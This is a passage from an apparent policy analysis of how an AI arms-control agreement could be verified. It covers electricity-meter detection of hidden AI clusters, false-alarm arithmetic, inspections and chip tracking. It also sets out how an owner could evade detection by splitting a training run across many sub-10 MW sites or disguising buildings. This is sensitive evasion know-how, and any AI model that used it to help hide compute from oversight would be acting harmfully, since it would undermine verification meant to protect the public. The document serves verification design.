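The odds start at 5 to 995, and each alarm multiplies them by 18. With a third test, about 97% of the alarms would be real, but every extra test misses some clusters. With two tests, each cluster has an 81% chance of setting off both alarms, so on average about one of the five is missed, and the chance of catching all five is only 35%.

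These figures assume that the tests are independent, meaning that an innocent site that sets off one test is no more likely than any other innocent site to set off the next. If half of the first test's false alarms were certain to set off the second test too, only about 13% of the sites that set off both would be real clusters. Running two different programs on the same meter data would probably give a result like this, because an aluminium smelter that set off one would often set off the other.

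Electricity records and satellite images are only partly independent, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as independent. Satellite images can rule out a paper mill, which has a steady load but doesn't look like a data centre from above. But an ordinary cloud data centre or a bitcoin mine can resemble an AI cluster in both. The two methods may also miss the same clusters, because an owner who disguises a building will probably try to hide its electricity use too. A better second test would use evidence with different weaknesses, such as chip sales records or a report from an employee.

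Declarations can help more than a better test. If owners declared 700 of the 1,000 loads and inspectors confirmed that those sites were innocent, 23% of the alarms would be real after one test and 85% after two tests. Without any declarations, halving the test's false alarm rate would raise the share of real alarms from one test from 8% to only 15%.

False alarms are a much bigger problem when searching for smaller sites. If the country had 20,000 steady loads above 1 MW and the same five clusters, one test would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Even among loads flagged by two independent tests, over 90% would be false alarms.

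### Splitting a training run across sites

An owner could also stay below the detection limit by dividing one training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 8.7 MW including overheads, compared with 174 MW if all the chips were in one place. They think 8.7 MW is probably too small a load to reveal a site, and that a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford to pay 30% more for a split run.

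Communication is the main obstacle to splitting a run across sites, because the chips in an ordinary run exchange results at every step. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps on its own share of the data. The sites then exchange only the overall change in their copies, combine the changes into one update and continue training.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reviewed evidence that such methods still work when some sites miss an exchange or hold different kinds of data. They also become more effective as models grow, and in some settings they beat ordinary training.

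A newer version removes much of the waiting. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), eight groups of chips in separate places trained about as fast as eight groups in one place, while ordinary training over the same distances was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The exchange between sites took less time than one computing step, so the chips could keep working during it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test that trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The method needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training.

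These tests are good evidence that split training works, but weaker evidence that it would work for a run on 100,000 chips. A model with twelve billion weights is about a fifteenth of the size of GPT-3, a model from 2020. The tests also took place openly, so nobody had to hide the traffic between sites or buy equipment in secret.

Splitting a run across sites doesn't reduce its total electricity use, and the chips within each site still compute and pause together. The power draw of 5,000 H100s could swing by up to 2.8 MW at every step, which a fast sensor on the site's own line could detect. More sites also give searchers more chances. If they had an independent 10% chance of finding each of 20 sites, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. But the same disguise might work at all 20, and finding one site with 5,000 chips would not show that a run on 100,000 was under way.

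Baker and colleagues argue that splitting training across sites hinders searches for buildings more than whistleblower programmes or the tracking of chips from the factory. More sites mean more staff who might talk, and dividing the chips among buildings doesn't change how many the owner had to buy.

### Open records and closed ones

A Chinese analyst doesn't need American consent to find out where America's big clusters are. Epoch AI publishes its estimates, and anyone can read building permits, regulators' cases and the minutes of public utility boards. The Federation of American Scientists also describes a more detailed model that SemiAnalysis sells to companies. An American analyst studying China has satellite images, tenders and local government notices, but would need a Chinese grid company's cooperation or a spy to get meter readings.

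The difference is smaller for sites that nobody is hiding. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American policy group SCSP, includes a map of AI data centres in China. The map covers only sites that outsiders have found, so it can't show how many they missed.

Even in the US, China can't get an individual customer's meter readings without help from a utility, a court or a spy. A secret government cluster on a military base might also be missing from most of the public records that reveal commercial sites. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities because it would make checking much harder.

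Under an agreement between the United States and China, the United States might find it harder to hand over complete data, because it would have to ask thousands of utilities for readings. China could collect nearly all of its readings from three grid companies. But rivals would have more reason to doubt China's data, because the government supplying the readings would also own the companies that took them. The American government would find it harder to pass off false readings, because outsiders could check them against regulators' cases, annual sales and other public records.

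Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the search for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents begins on the day the agreement takes effect. Clusters above 1,000 follow by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as useful only for clusters above 10,000. Governments would therefore need electricity data before the agreement begins, when they have the least reason to cooperate. The draft suggests that countries prepare by gathering intelligence and volunteering information about large sites. In one possible path to an agreement, the United States and China would first exchange confidential lists of data centre locations and capacities every year.

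### Shared meter data, inspections and chip records

Scher and colleagues argue that electricity data are "generally less sensitive than other intelligence sources" and therefore easier to share. This is reasonable if they mean that a government can pass on a suspicious load figure without exposing a spy. It is much less convincing for a country handing over its own grid records. A list of every steady load above 10 MW could include weapons plants, naval yards and chip factories, and American analysts used this sort of information to estimate how much uranium the Soviet Union could enrich. The Chinese and American militaries would both have good reason to refuse to share such a list.

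The two sides could exchange less information. Each could list its customers above 10 MW with only the region, type of business and monthly energy use, and the other could ask for more detail on a few. An owner could have registered a cluster as a factory, so the other side would have to compare the entries with satellite images and visit some of the sites.

Arms control treaties offer precedents for visits. Wasil and colleagues note that the New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 inspections a year, and that the chemical weapons treaty allows short-notice inspections when one country suspects another. At 18 a year, checking the 54 sites flagged by a single test would take three years, while checking the six or seven left after a second independent test would take less than five months. Each visit could be quick, since anyone inside a large data centre can tell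 what it is, according to Scher and colleagues.

A government might not want foreign inspectors in a data centre that runs its classified networks. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that over 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. Many visits would therefore expose sensitive sites that held no AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host country's representatives stay with inspectors throughout, as in nuclear inspections. The host could still refuse entry to hide a cluster, but an agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation.

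Tracking chips avoids many of these visits. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips that matter, according to Scher and Thiergart, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if every new chip went to a monitored site, governments would need to search for hidden clusters only once, at the start of the agreement. Electricity records would then mainly help to find chips sold before the agreement began.

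Of the 20.2 million AI chips in the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 15.7 million have a known owner. They think much of the remainder is also traceable, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If those were H100s in one place, they would draw more than 1,700 MW, which no grid company could overlook. Keeping every site below 10 MW would take more than 170 sites. Chip records therefore put an upper bound on total hidden computing capacity, and electricity records on how much of it can be hidden at one site.

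The side that holds smuggled chips would have the most to lose from a full count. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The owners would have to declare these chips and would want a promise that they could keep them. China might also be reluctant to show how many chips Huawei makes, because that would reveal how well American export controls are working. To protect American companies' customers, the draft suggests that foreign inspectors check samples of the sales records instead of reading them all.

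A neutral body could hold the meter data and sales records and tell each side only about sites that fail an agreed test. Baker and colleagues think countries might trust such a body more than a rival's inspectors, but it could take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence services. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies.
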